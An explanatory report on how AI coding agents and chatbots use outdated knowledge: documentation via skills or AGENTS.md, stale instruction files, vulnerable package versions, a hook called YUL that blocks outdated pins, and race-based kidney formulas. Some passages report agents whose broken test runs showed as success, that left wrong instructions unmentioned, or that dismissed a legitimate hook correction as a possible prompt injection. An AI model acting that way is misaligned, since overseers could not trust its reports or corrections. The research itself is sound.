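The skill contained the right documentation, but the agent never opened it in 56% of cases. That can't fully explain the second row, because the agent opened the skill in the other 44% and the pass rate still didn't rise. It may have opened the skill mainly on tasks it would have passed anyway. Agents can also use a suitable skill badly. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) describes runs in which agents applied a skill mechanically or missed one of its conditions.

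Vercel then added a line to AGENTS.md telling the agent to explore the project first and open the skill afterwards, and the agent opened the skill more than 95% of the time. When the instruction was instead "You MUST invoke the skill", the agent read the documentation first and paid too little attention to the project. In a task on the new caching feature, it wrote the page correctly but missed a required change to the project's configuration file. When told to explore first, it made both changes.

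For the last setup, Vercel put the documentation in a folder inside the project and an 8-kilobyte list of the files in AGENTS.md, with an instruction to prefer retrieved information over what the model had learned in training. The agent could always see this list of topics and a reminder that its own knowledge might be out of date, but it still had to open the correct file, because the list gives only file names. Vercel's explanation for the perfect score, that the agent no longer had to decide whether to look something up, is therefore only partly right. The third row is the fairest comparison, because the agent also had an instruction in AGENTS.md there. The test doesn't show how much of the remaining 21 points came from the list and how much from the different instruction.

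Vercel does not name the model or say how many tasks it used. All the percentages in the table fit a set of 19 tasks. If there were 19, the gap between the last two rows would be four tasks, and the drop in the test column from 63% to 58% would be one task. Vercel suggests this drop may mean that an unused skill distracts the agent.

A larger run from March 2026 gives better evidence that the documentation itself helps. Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* covers 21 tasks and 12 combinations of model and coding agent, with and without the documentation that AGENTS.md points to. All 12 combinations did better with the documentation, and the average pass rate rose from 64% to 88%. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 71% to 100%, and Kimi K2.5 from 19% to 52%. The smallest gains were nine or ten points. MiniMax M2.7 had one of these and still passed only 62% of the tasks. The run didn't test a skill, so it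 doesn't show which method is better.

Both companies were testing their own products. Each wrote the tasks, the documentation and the rule for passing, and Google trimmed its skill after seeing results on the same 117 prompts. Vercel chose tasks about functions missing from the models' training data, where documentation should help most. Its preference for AGENTS.md over skills doesn't look self-serving, though, because Vercel also runs a public directory of skills and had expected skills to perform better.

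### What Next.js ships now

Vercel built its result into Next.js. Since version 16.2, which Next.js (2026) announced in March, the package has included the full documentation as plain text files. New projects also get an AGENTS.md file with a notice that directs agents to these files. In version 16.3, the development server adds this notice to existing projects if it detects a coding agent. The notice begins "This is NOT the Next.js you know" and directs the agent to read the relevant guide before writing any code and to heed deprecation notices. Developers can turn the notice off.

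The documentation comes with the package, so it changes only when the developer upgrades. A project that remains on 16.2 keeps the documentation for 16.2. This deals with both version problems in Python projects, where models called functions that were too old for some projects and too new for others.

Next.js has also withdrawn its skills that taught general knowledge of the framework. It still publishes skills for multi-step tasks, such as turning on a new caching system one feature at a time. Google has kept its skill but now supplements it with a server that agents can search for up-to-date pages, and with suggested rules for AGENTS.md that forbid the old SDKs by name.

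### Instructions that go out of date

A skill contains information that will go out of date. Schmid and McDonald warn that users have to update skills by hand, so old ones could stay in their projects, "doing more harm than good". In his talk, McDonald adds that nothing alerts a user when a skill is a year out of date. Google's skill lists model names that change every few months and includes an instruction that its rules override the training data. An old copy of this file could steer a newer model away from an SDK it has since learned to use.

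Nobody has measured this for the Gemini skill, but Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues tested something similar in *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026). They found three lines in the instruction files of real projects that had been correct until the developers moved some code. Over 732 runs, they had two current models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, fix bugs in those projects with the outdated line, a corrected line or no line.

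One of the old lines was a command for running tests in a folder that no longer existed. The agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs. The command found no tests, but the agents usually shortened its output with another program, so the system reported success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check after the fix tested nothing. The agents recovered, usually within a couple of steps, and fixed the bug in 79 of the 80 runs. Sonnet needed about two more tool calls per run than with the corrected line, while Haiku's runs varied too much to show a difference.

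Outdated lines misled the agents more often when the task led them to those lines. The agents followed outdated directions for adding a component in 55 of 80 runs, but an old file location that none of the tasks required had no effect in any of 84 runs. Correcting a line stopped agents from using the old path altogether. Deleting it helped less, because they sometimes guessed the old folder from the layout of the code.

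The agents did not correct the instruction file in any of the 732 runs, so the next session would have started with the same mistake. They had been asked only to fix a bug, and editing other files without being asked can cause problems. But their final messages rarely mentioned the mistake, and none suggested correcting the file. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite a survey by Treude and Baltes that found possibly outdated references to code in the instruction files of 23% of 356 projects.

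### A study of 270 library updates

In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the documentation is already in the prompt. The Google and Vercel tests can't show this, because in both the agent still had to open at least one file. The researchers collected 270 changes from eight Python libraries, including NumPy, SciPy and PyTorch, all in versions released after December 2023. Developers had deprecated or removed a function in 45 cases, modified one in 128 and added one in 97. Eleven models, all with training data from before that date, had to write a short example that used the updated function.

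In the first condition, the prompt contained only a short notice of the change, for example that SciPy had dropped its histogram function and that programmers should use numpy.histogram instead. In the second, it also contained the function's full documentation.

Ashik and colleagues score the results in two stages. If *N* is the number of examples, *A* the number that make some use of the update and *E* the number of those that also run without an error, then

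adoption rate = *A* / *N*

executable rate = *E* / *A*.

The adoption rate overstates correct use because it counts code that calls the new function with the wrong arguments. Another model, GPT-5 mini, judged adoption and agreed with human reviewers on 91.4% of a sample of 1,000. The executable rate excludes code that ignores the update, because that code may still run using another function.

With the notice alone, the average adoption rate was 74.64% and the executable rate 42.55%. Documentation raised them to 92.87% and 66.36%. The second pair of figures is easy to misread as the share of all examples that worked. That share is *E* / *N*, and adding up the counts for the 11 models gives the following results:

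| Type of change | Examples | Notice only | With documentation | With documentation, reasoning and self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated or removed | 495 | 31% | 73% | 78% |
| Modified | 1,408 | 35% | 50% | 59% |
| Added | 1,067 | 33% | 61% | 73% |
| All | 2,970 | 34% | 58% | 67% |

In the last column, the prompt also told the model to reason through the change first, then check its code for problems such as deprecated functions and invented arguments, and rewrite it if a check failed. Most of the benefit came from the self-check. The 11.33% improvement in the executable rate that Ashik and colleagues report is relative; the rate rose by about 7.5 percentage points, from 66.4% to 73.9%.

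Documentation didn't help every model with every type of change. For modified functions, GPT-4o mini, the strongest of the 11 models, produced 94 working examples out of 128 with the notice alone and 87 with the documentation added. CodeLlama-13B's count fell from 44 to 17. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar problem with the long API specification, though Ashik and colleagues don't establish whether length was the cause here.

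### Knowledge conflict as the explanation

Ashik and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to knowledge conflict between the supplied documentation and what the models learned in training. If the training data contained thousands of calls to a function in the old form, a few lines of documentation may not outweigh them. Supplying a revised clinical guideline to a model can create the same kind of conflict.

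This would explain why modified functions were the hardest. A replacement usually has a new name, but a modified function often keeps its old one, so the model has to depart from a familiar call at a single argument. The most common failure to adopt a modification (43.4% of cases) was using the right function but ignoring the change to its parameters. In *LibEvoBench*, too, outdated parameters had outlasted outdated function names.

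In one example, GPT-4o mini failed to use numpy.unique_values, a function that NumPy added in June 2024, even though the prompt included the documentation and instructions to reason and self-check. The model instead called the older numpy.unique and stored the result in a variable named unique_values.

The errors as a whole support a weaker conclusion. Even with the reasoning and self-check instructions, models ignored the update in 195 examples. In another 781, they adopted it but wrote code that failed. Of the 195, 16.4% used only the old function and 12.3% mixed old and new, for a total of about 56 examples, or under 2% of all those in the study. In a further 42.1% of the 195, the model disregarded the update altogether, as with numpy.unique, and some of these are probably conflicts too.

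Of the 781 examples that failed to run, 47.9% had errors unrelated to the update, such as faulty syntax. Another 26.6% had wrong parameters, and 16% had false assumptions about what the function does. Some of these mistakes may come from older versions of the functions in the model's training data, but newly added functions have no older version. Like *GitChameleon 2.0*, the study has no comparison group of unchanged functions. Knowledge conflict convincingly explains some of the failures, but weak programming ability probably explains more.

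### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is in the models tested. Ashik and colleagues needed models that could not have been trained on the changes, so they chose ones with training data from 2023 or earlier. Ten of the 11 are open models with between 1.3 billion and 34 billion parameters, and the other is GPT-4o mini. In Google's results, the same skill brought Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 17% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 97%. Newer models have improved further. For Nuxt, another web framework, an undated table in Nuxt's *AI Agent Evaluations* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon at 100% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 97%, though the table doesn't indicate whether they had documentation.

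The tests also had different requirements. To pass Google's, a model only had to pick the right SDK, which is named in the skill. Ashik and colleagues required code that ran, written in a single answer without testing. A coding agent in a real project can usually run its code and correct the errors, which raised scores considerably in *GitChameleon 2.0*. Running the code would catch most of the syntax errors and many of the wrong parameters in the 270-update study, but not a deprecated function that still works.

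The two skills probably had different results because the need for one was more obvious. In Google's published examples, the user asks about the Gemini API by name, which closely matches the skill's description, and the model had little else to do but open the skill. Vercel's agent had a whole project to explore, and its tasks may have looked like ordinary web development. According to Next.js, agents often fail to recognise when they should search the documentation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 likewise never used the search tool it was given in *LibEvoBench*.

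Vercel's result also doesn't show that AGENTS.md files improve agents' work in general. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points on average, which could easily be chance. Model-written files lowered it by about two points on the same tasks, also within the range of chance, and raised costs by 23%. The agents followed the instructions, which led them to explore and test more.

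Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared coding agents given no instructions, instructions that were always in view, or documentation they could open when they chose. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 53% of its runs without instructions and 56% with either instructions or documentation. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did slightly worse with either one than with neither. The study used only 17 tasks, so it could have detected only a very large effect. Khatri also examined why the agents had narrowly failed. One task required code that renewed a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that waited for a failure and then tried again. A file of facts about the project wouldn't have prevented that mistake, but an agent that has never seen the function connection() needs to read the documentation to use it correctly.

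## Outdated package versions with known security flaws

Current documentation helps a coding agent write code for a library version that somebody has already chosen. In a new project, the agent often chooses the version itself, and an old version can have known security flaws even if the code that uses it is correct.

A program lists the packages it depends on in a manifest file, such as requirements.txt in Python or package.json in JavaScript. An installer reads the list and downloads each package from a registry, such as the Python Package Index (PyPI). An entry can pin one exact release (requests==2.31.0), allow a range (requests>=2.31.0) or give only the package's name, in which case the installer normally takes the latest release. A pinned package will still install at the same version a year later, but without any newer security fixes until somebody changes the version number.

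Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each known security flaw a number, such as CVE-2023-50782. Databases such as Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV) link each flaw to the package versions it affects. Installers don't normally check these databases, so a version with known flaws installs like any other. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrote working code using the Python encryption package `cryptography` and specified version 41.0.3, which has seven known flaws.

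Upgrading the Python package cryptography to version 41.0.3 was good security advice for about five weeks from August 2023. According to OSV's *GHSA jm77 qphf c4w8* (2023), the upgrade fixed flaws in the copy of OpenSSL, an encryption library, that came with versions 0.8 to 41.0.2. OpenSSL announced more flaws on 8 September, and GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Cryptography package* lists 41.0.3 among the affected versions. Another flaw, CVE-2023-50782, followed in February 2024. According to VersionEye's *Python/cryptography/1.4*, it may let an attacker decrypt captured messages from some servers.

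### How often models choose flawed versions

Wang, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 Python questions posted on Stack Overflow since 2020, a set they call PinTrace, and had ten models answer each one in a single reply. One prompt asked for the version number in a comment beside every import, and another asked for a requirements.txt file with a version for each package. The models gave versions far more often in the comments. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of its package references in comments, but for only 6% in requirements.txt. Across the ten models, the share ranged from 27% to 95% in comments and from 6% to 59% in requirements.txt.

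The main measure is

exposed share = (tasks with at least one flawed version) / (all 1,000 tasks).

With versions in comments, it ranged from 36.7% for Qwen3-30B to 55.7% for Kimi K2.5.

Wang and colleagues describe these as shares of the tasks in which a model specified versions, but the formula divides by all tasks and treats a package with no version as its latest release as of February 2026. The most common flawed version in the results is Django 6.0.1, which appears 400 times across all ten models. Django 6.0 came out in December 2025, after the knowledge cutoffs of nine of those models, so most of the 400 were probably imports with no version. GPT-5.4's results give a rough idea of how much old versions add to the rates. When it wrote requirements.txt and left out nearly all versions, 28.1% of tasks still counted as exposed, compared with 46.2% when it named versions in comments. PinTrace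 also includes only packages with at least one flaw on record, so the rates would be lower for packages in general.

Between 63% and 75% of the flawed versions had a high or critical severity rating, compared with 29% of all recorded flaws in Python packages. The comparison is a little unfair because a version with several flaws is more likely to include a severe one.

The models named old package versions, with median release dates 9 to 31 months before each model's cutoff. Kimi K2.5 has the shortest lag and Qwen3.5 the longest because their cutoffs differ (April 2024 and January 2026). Their median versions came out only a month apart, in July and June 2023. Neither company publishes its cutoff, so Wang and colleagues asked the models, which makes these two lags less certain than GPT-5.4's lag of about 16 months. Still, there is little sign that newer training data led to newer choices.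 The questions may be part of the reason the versions were old, since more than half date from 2020 or 2021, and old code in a prompt also makes models more likely to call deprecated functions.

The models also tended to choose the same versions. When they gave a version for requests, a package for fetching web pages, they chose 2.31.0 in 75% of cases, although the package has more than 50 releases. A flaw in a version chosen this often can spread to many programs at once.

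Depending on the model, 72% to 91% of the distinct flaws in the package versions it specified were public before its training cutoff. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models could in principle have avoided these flaws. To do so, however, a model would have to connect the version number with a separate flaw report when it writes the import.

Another 11% of the package references in the comment test matched no available release. For example, models often wrote opencv-python 4.8.0, but the real releases have a fourth number, as in 4.8.0.74. The installer rejects these versions, most of which are fabricated rather than outdated.

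### Versions that no longer install

Old versions also stopped programs from running. Wang and colleagues installed each answer's packages under Python 3.12 and checked automatically for calls that the installed versions don't support. When the models gave versions in comments, 20% to 63% of answers passed. The researchers then ran the models' answers to 724 tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems with tests. GPT-5.4 passed 49%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18% and the other eight models between 6% and 16%. When the models listed packages in requirements.txt instead, most packages had no version, so the installer took the latest, and the models passed 30% to 51% of the tasks.

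For every model except GPT-5.4, most of the BigCodeBench tasks with versions in comments failed before any test could run, usually because the packages would not install. Some pinned packages conflicted with each other, and others needed distutils, a module that Python removed in version 3.12. DeepSeek V3.2's versions suited an older Python. Its answers passed the BigCodeBench check 34% of the time under Python 3.12 and 91% of the time when the researchers repeated the check under 3.10. Some failures had other causes. In PinTrace, MiniMax M2.5 wrote code with invalid syntax in 337 tasks while adding the comments, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 126.

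Wang and colleagues ran a separate experiment to test whether failed installations would have worked with slightly different versions. They selected answers that had failed to install and contained no versions with known flaws. Without changing the code, they replaced each failing version with releases up to three places earlier or later, trying at most 40 combinations per answer. This fixed the installation in 17% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 55% for Qwen3-30B. Over all ten models, it fixed 746 of 1,657 cases, or 45%, and only five of those repairs introduced a new flaw. The choice of version clearly caused the failures that were fixed. The rest may have needed a release further away, so 45% is a minimum for the share of failures caused by the choice of version.

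### Asking for safe versions and supplying them

Wang and colleagues then changed the prompt. They first told the models to avoid versions with known flaws. In a separate test, they supplied a version for each package, choosing the latest release with no known flaw or, if there was none, the release with the fewest. The table shows five of the ten models:

| Model | Tasks with a flaw: no help | Told to avoid flaws | Given versions | Tests passed: no help | Told to avoid flaws | Given versions |
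|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% | 48.6% | 46.8% | 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% | 7.3% | 23.6% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% | 18.2% | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.0% | 54.6% | 25.0% | 15.6% | 18.9% | 41.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.7% | 54.9% | 22.3% | 13.5% | 28.7% | 42.4% |

The instruction made almost no difference to security, and Sonnet's exposed share rose by about four percentage points. It did help some models produce code that ran, perhaps because they chose somewhat newer versions. Supplying the versions cut the exposed share to between 11% and 28% across the ten models. Some of the remaining flaws were in packages the models had added on their own.

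The supplied versions came from the same database that the researchers used for scoring, so a large improvement was to be expected if the models followed the list, and they mostly did. When the prompt also included descriptions of each package's functions, the models' test scores rose or fell by no more than about four points.

### What agents do in real projects

A coding agent can look up a package's version number, whereas a model that answers in a single reply has to recall it. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined pull requests (proposed changes) from 2,807 GitHub projects. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a known flaw in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for people. In PinTrace, with versions in comments, the corresponding rate was 33% to 46%. Part of the gap arises because Singla and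 colleagues counted packages of every kind and only flaws that were public when the agent proposed the change, while PinTrace counts all flaws known by February 2026.

When agents chose a package version with a known security flaw, a safe version already existed 87% of the time. Agents also introduced slightly more flawed versions than they removed (924 against 826), while people removed three times as many as they introduced. The two groups may have been doing different tasks, though. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that agents added new packages in only 1.3% of pull requests, and specified a version in 75% of those cases.

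The two studies of security flaws differ on how hard it is to repair a bad choice. Singla and colleagues found that 58% of the agents' flawed versions had a fix in the same major series (the releases that share a first number), so the upgrade should usually be easy. Wang and colleagues found no safe release in the same series for 95% of their flawed versions, but they counted a release as safe only if it had no known flaws, and they counted each version once, no matter how often the models chose it. Singla and colleagues' lower standard is probably more relevant to a developer who has one warning to resolve.

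### Checking every version against the registry

In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) ran the most direct recent test of agents. They wrote 60 tasks around heavily downloaded packages, ten for each of six package systems, and ran each task three times. In the prompts, they asked for a feature, such as a script for heavy numerical computation, without mentioning any package. The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and the open coding agent OpenCode, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

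Among the runs in which the agent used the expected package, Opus declared an outdated version in 29% and DeepSeek in 39%. The results depended heavily on the package system:

| Package system | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
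| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |

Without GitHub Actions, the rates fall to 10% and 22%. GitHub Actions runs automatic jobs such as tests, and developers type the version of each step into a file by hand. For example, the agents wrote actions/checkout@v4 when the latest release was v7.0.1. In Python and JavaScript, the agents mostly used a command such as uv add or npm install, which looks up the latest version and records it. In PinTrace, by contrast, models had to write Python versions from memory.

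Maven shows the same effect within one system. Opus looked up versions in the central registry in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek in only 14. Looking up a version didn't always help. One search service that DeepSeek used was out of date. In another run, DeepSeek found that the latest release of a database package was 26.7.0, the first under a new numbering scheme, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

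YUL is a program that checks these choices. It uses a hook, a command that the agent's software runs automatically at a fixed point, so the model can't forget to run it. The check works as follows:

1. The agent tries to write a manifest, or to run an installation command that names a version.
2. YUL intercepts the action before the file reaches the disk or the command runs.
3. It reads the packages and looks up the latest stable release of each one in the registry.
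4. If a pin is older than that release, a range excludes it or the package doesn't exist, YUL blocks the action and returns a message with the correction.
5. The agent tries again, and YUL repeats the check until every entry passes.

If a manifest pins numpy 1.26.4, YUL instructs the agent to use 2.5.4. If it limits pandas to releases below version 3, YUL suggests a range that includes the latest release, 3.0.6. YUL would accept numpy>=1.26.4 because that range includes the latest release, although the installer might still pick an older one.

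With YUL running, Opus corrected its outdated version in 39 of 42 runs (93%) and DeepSeek in 52 of 54 (96%). Two of Opus's failures were in a section of the Cargo manifest that YUL doesn't read, and the third run needed an older version for compatibility.

DeepSeek failed twice because it treated the corrections as untrustworthy. The suggested releases were newer than its training data, and in 11 runs it treated the correction as a possible prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted in text the model reads. In one run it concluded that "v7 doesn't exist". It usually accepted the correction eventually, sometimes after checking it on GitHub. Opus applied the same corrections without objecting. Claude Code labels the correction as coming from a hook and tells the model to treat hook messages as if they came from the user, while OpenCode returns it as an unexplained error.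 The way the software presents a correction can therefore affect whether the model accepts it.

Sharma and colleagues checked which version the manifest listed, but not whether the finished program worked or had a known flaw. The high success rates show that agents will move to the latest release when forced to, which is good only if that release is the right one.

### When the latest release is the wrong choice

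Both agents in the YUL test chose some outdated versions deliberately. They used an old release of a Go package because later ones needed a newer version of Go than the machine had. For a project that had to run on Java 7, they usually chose an old release of the Kotlin language. The study counts these choices as outdated, so in some of the runs it counts as corrected, YUL may have overridden a sound choice.

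A very new release can also be dangerous. In September 2025, an attacker tricked the maintainer of several JavaScript packages into giving up login details, then published malicious versions of chalk, debug and around a dozen others. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reports that the code redirected cryptocurrency payments and stayed online for about two hours. A program that always installs the latest release could have installed a malicious version during that time. In March 2026, attackers did the same with axios, another popular package, using a version that gave them remote control of the user's computer.

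Many developers therefore wait before they accept a new release. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates, has waited three days by default since July 2026 (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Updates that fix a known security flaw skip the wait. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects before the default arrived, when developers had to turn the feature on themselves. Only 135 had done so, mostly for security reasons, and the most common general delay was seven days. The programmer Simon Willison lists seven package tools that added or extended a similar delay setting between September 2025 and February 2026.

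YUL works against this precaution because it classes a release as outdated even if the next one came out only an hour ago, and directs the agent to install the new one. To combine the two, the check could require the latest release that is at least three days old, with Dependabot's exception for security fixes. GitHub points out that a waiting period does little against malicious code that stays dormant for longer.

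An upgrade can also break the code in an existing project. In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can repair it. They started with 4,660 pull requests in which a tool such as Dependabot had proposed an upgrade and a person had changed more code before accepting it. They used these to build DepBench, a set of 203 tasks in five package systems.

To make sure that each task really depended on the upgrade, they split the original change into the new version numbers (*m*), the developer's repair (*c*) and the updated tests (*t*). With *b* as the project before the change, a task had to meet four conditions:

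*b* passes;
*b* + *m* + *t* fails;
*b* + *m* + *c* + *t* passes;
*b* + *c* + *t* fails.

The second condition shows that the upgrade breaks something, and the third shows that the developer's repair fixes it. The fourth excludes repairs that would pass the new tests without the upgrade.

The agents had to make the upgrade and repair the code without seeing *c* or *t*. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, solved 100 of the 203 tasks, or 49.3%. The same model solved only 70 in Claude Code, so the software around the model mattered too. All ten combinations failed on the same 65 tasks. Stronger models have come out since, and the set contains only upgrades that needed a repair, so an ordinary upgrade is much more likely to succeed than the ones tested here.

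The most common problem was incomplete repair, found in 36.5% of failures. In one project, the new version of a package for GitLab, a code-hosting service, stored ID numbers in a larger number type. Two agents changed the type in one part of the project but converted the numbers back to the old type in another. In 31.5% of failures, the repaired code ran but behaved incorrectly. The new version of Gremlin, a database query language, reports an error when a number grows too large, but two agents wrote extra code to preserve the old behaviour.

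A project's own tests may not reveal such a mistake. Luo and colleagues cite a September 2026 report from Spotify about an automated upgrade that passed its safety checks but failed after release, affecting users.

They also wrote a skill with instructions for the agent to read the migration notes for the exact version, search the whole project for affected code and test again after the last edit. With the skill, GPT-5.5 solved 115 tasks instead of 100 in Copilot CLI, and 105 instead of 99 in Codex. They designed the skill after studying failures on the same tasks, so the gain could be smaller on other projects.

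## Kidney function formulas that adjust for race

Medical software can keep using an old formula until somebody changes it, just as a program can keep using an old package version. For years, US laboratories estimated kidney function with a formula that made many Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were. Jazmin Evans, a student in Philadelphia, joined the waiting list for a kidney transplant in April 2019. Her hospital later reviewed her old test results and found she should have qualified in September 2015, according to PBS's *A racially biased test kept thousands of Black people*. The hospital credited her with the lost time, and she received a kidney in July 2023.

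In her case, the formula was in the laboratories' own software, so no chatbot was involved. But language models also learned the formula from their training texts, and in 2023 researchers found that chatbots were still recommending that doctors adjust for race.

### The 2009 and 2021 formulas

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. GFR is difficult to measure, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. A lower estimated GFR (eGFR) means worse kidney function.

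The first widely used formula, MDRD, dates from 1999 and included race. Its developers justified this by stating that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* quotes this statement and calls it a misconception. Muscle produces creatinine, so more muscle would explain a high creatinine level in someone with healthy kidneys. The later version of MDRD multiplies a Black patient's result by 1.212.

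In 2009, the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published a more accurate formula. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, the group pooled ten studies that had measured GFR directly, then used regression to find which variables predicted it. Race was one of them, and the formula multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159.

The 2009 formula and its 2021 replacement have the same form. With *S* as the creatinine level in milligrams per decilitre,

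eGFR = *c* × min(*S*/κ, 1)ᵅ × max(*S*/κ, 1)ᵝ × *a*ᵃᵍᵉ × *f* [if female] × *r* [if Black],

where κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. One of the two creatinine terms always equals 1, so α applies to low creatinine and β to high. The US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases (NIDDK) publishes the values for both, the old ones in NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference* and the new ones in NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults*:

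| Value | 2009 formula | 2021 formula |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | 141 | 142 |
| α, women | −0.329 | −0.241 |
| α, men | −0.411 | −0.302 |
| β | −1.209 | −1.200 |
| *a* | 0.993 | 0.9938 |
| *f* | 1.018 | 1.012 |
| *r* | 1.159 | none |

### Why the multiplier went

In July 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force to reconsider the use of race. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists, the task force worked for ten months and compared the options on six criteria, including accuracy against measured GFR, the consequences for patients' care, and whether laboratories could put the change into practice. It recommended that all US laboratories switch to the 2021 formula immediately. The Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine repeats this advice in *Improving Equity in Chronic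 Kidney Disease Care*.

The main objections to the multiplier were that race is a social category and a poor proxy for a patient's biology, and that a higher estimate can delay diagnosis and treatment. But the 2021 formula, which removed it, underestimates GFR by an average of about 4% in Black patients and overestimates it by about 4% in everyone else, according to NIDDK. Researchers disagree about how serious this is. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* contrasts a study by Inker and colleagues, which found only modest bias after removing race, with one by Hsu and colleagues, which found larger bias and poorer accuracy. Both groups saw promise in cystatin C, another substance in the blood, which predicts GFR about equally well whatever the patient's race. NIDDK prefers a formula that uses both creatinine and cystatin C, particularly when the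 estimate is near a treatment threshold, but laboratories don't routinely measure cystatin C.

The 2009 formula is superseded guidance, not simply an arithmetic mistake. The responsible bodies weighed accuracy against other considerations and told laboratories to stop using it.

### A patient near the threshold

Take a Black man of 60 whose creatinine is 3.5. Dividing by 0.9 gives 3.89, so only the second creatinine term matters:

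2009: 141 × 3.89⁻¹·²⁰⁹ × 0.993⁶⁰ × 1.159 ≈ 20.8

2021: 142 × 3.89⁻¹·²⁰⁰ × 0.9938⁶⁰ ≈ 19.2

In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney once their eGFR falls to 20. This man qualifies under the new formula but not under the old one. A white man of the same age with the same creatinine would have qualified under the old formula, which gave him an eGFR of 17.9.

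Even this small gap delays the start of the wait. For a 60-year-old man, the 2009 formula gives a result of 20 at a creatinine level of about 3.19 if he is white and 3.61 if he is Black. The 2021 formula gives that result at 3.38 for both. The time between those levels depends on how fast the disease progresses.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US transplant rules, banned race-based eGFR formulas in July 2022. Its notice *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* acknowledges that these formulas could delay the start of a Black candidate's waiting time. From January 2023, hospitals could have that time restored. According to SRTR, the national registry of transplant recipients, hospitals had to document that the candidate's eGFR was above 20 with the race-based formula but would have been 20 or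 lower without race. The man in the example would meet that requirement.

HealthDay (2026), citing a study by Khazanchi and colleagues, reports that 21,119 candidates regained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time between January 2023 and June 2025. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among others. Schold, a researcher at CU Anschutz in Colorado, found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the first year. Not every Black candidate had lost time; some patients had started dialysis before they joined the list, so their eGFR mattered less.

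Hospitals needed both the old and new formulas to make these corrections. NIDDK also keeps the old formulas online so that doctors can interpret earlier results, and advises them to use a single formula to track a patient's results over time. A model is therefore right to give the 2009 formula when asked about a laboratory report from 2015, but not when a doctor asks how to calculate eGFR today.

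### What chatbots answered in 2023

Between May and August 2023, *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested nine questions on four chatbots: ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Four physicians wrote the questions, drawing on withdrawn formulas and on a 2016 study of false beliefs among medical students and residents. Each model answered every question five times, with the conversation cleared in between, giving 45 answers per model. Two physicians checked each answer for debunked claims about race, and a third settled disagreements.

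All four models made such claims in some answers. When asked "How do I calculate eGFR?", GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each produced some answers with instructions to take race into account, and some that justified this with the old claim about muscle mass. They gave similar answers when the question was about a Black woman. Bard answered when the question used "estimate" but not when it used "calculate".

Some of the nine questions concerned practices that had once been official, and others concerned beliefs that were never sound:

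| Subject | Earlier status | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | Official formula, replaced in 2021 | Some used race, even when the question didn't mention it |
| Lung capacity | Official adjustment, rejected by the American Thoracic Society in 2023 | Some used race, but only when the question mentioned it |
| Skin thickness | Never sound | All four models described a difference that doesn't exist |
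| Pain threshold | Never sound | GPT-4 was right every time; some of Claude's answers claimed a biological difference |
| Brain size | Never sound | All four models correctly said there is no difference |

Only the first two subjects can produce stale answers in the sense used here. The muscle claim is harder to classify because it was the published reason for an official formula but never had good evidence. A model could learn the 2021 formula and still repeat the claim when someone asks why the old one included race. Some answers also contained made-up equations for eGFR or lung capacity.

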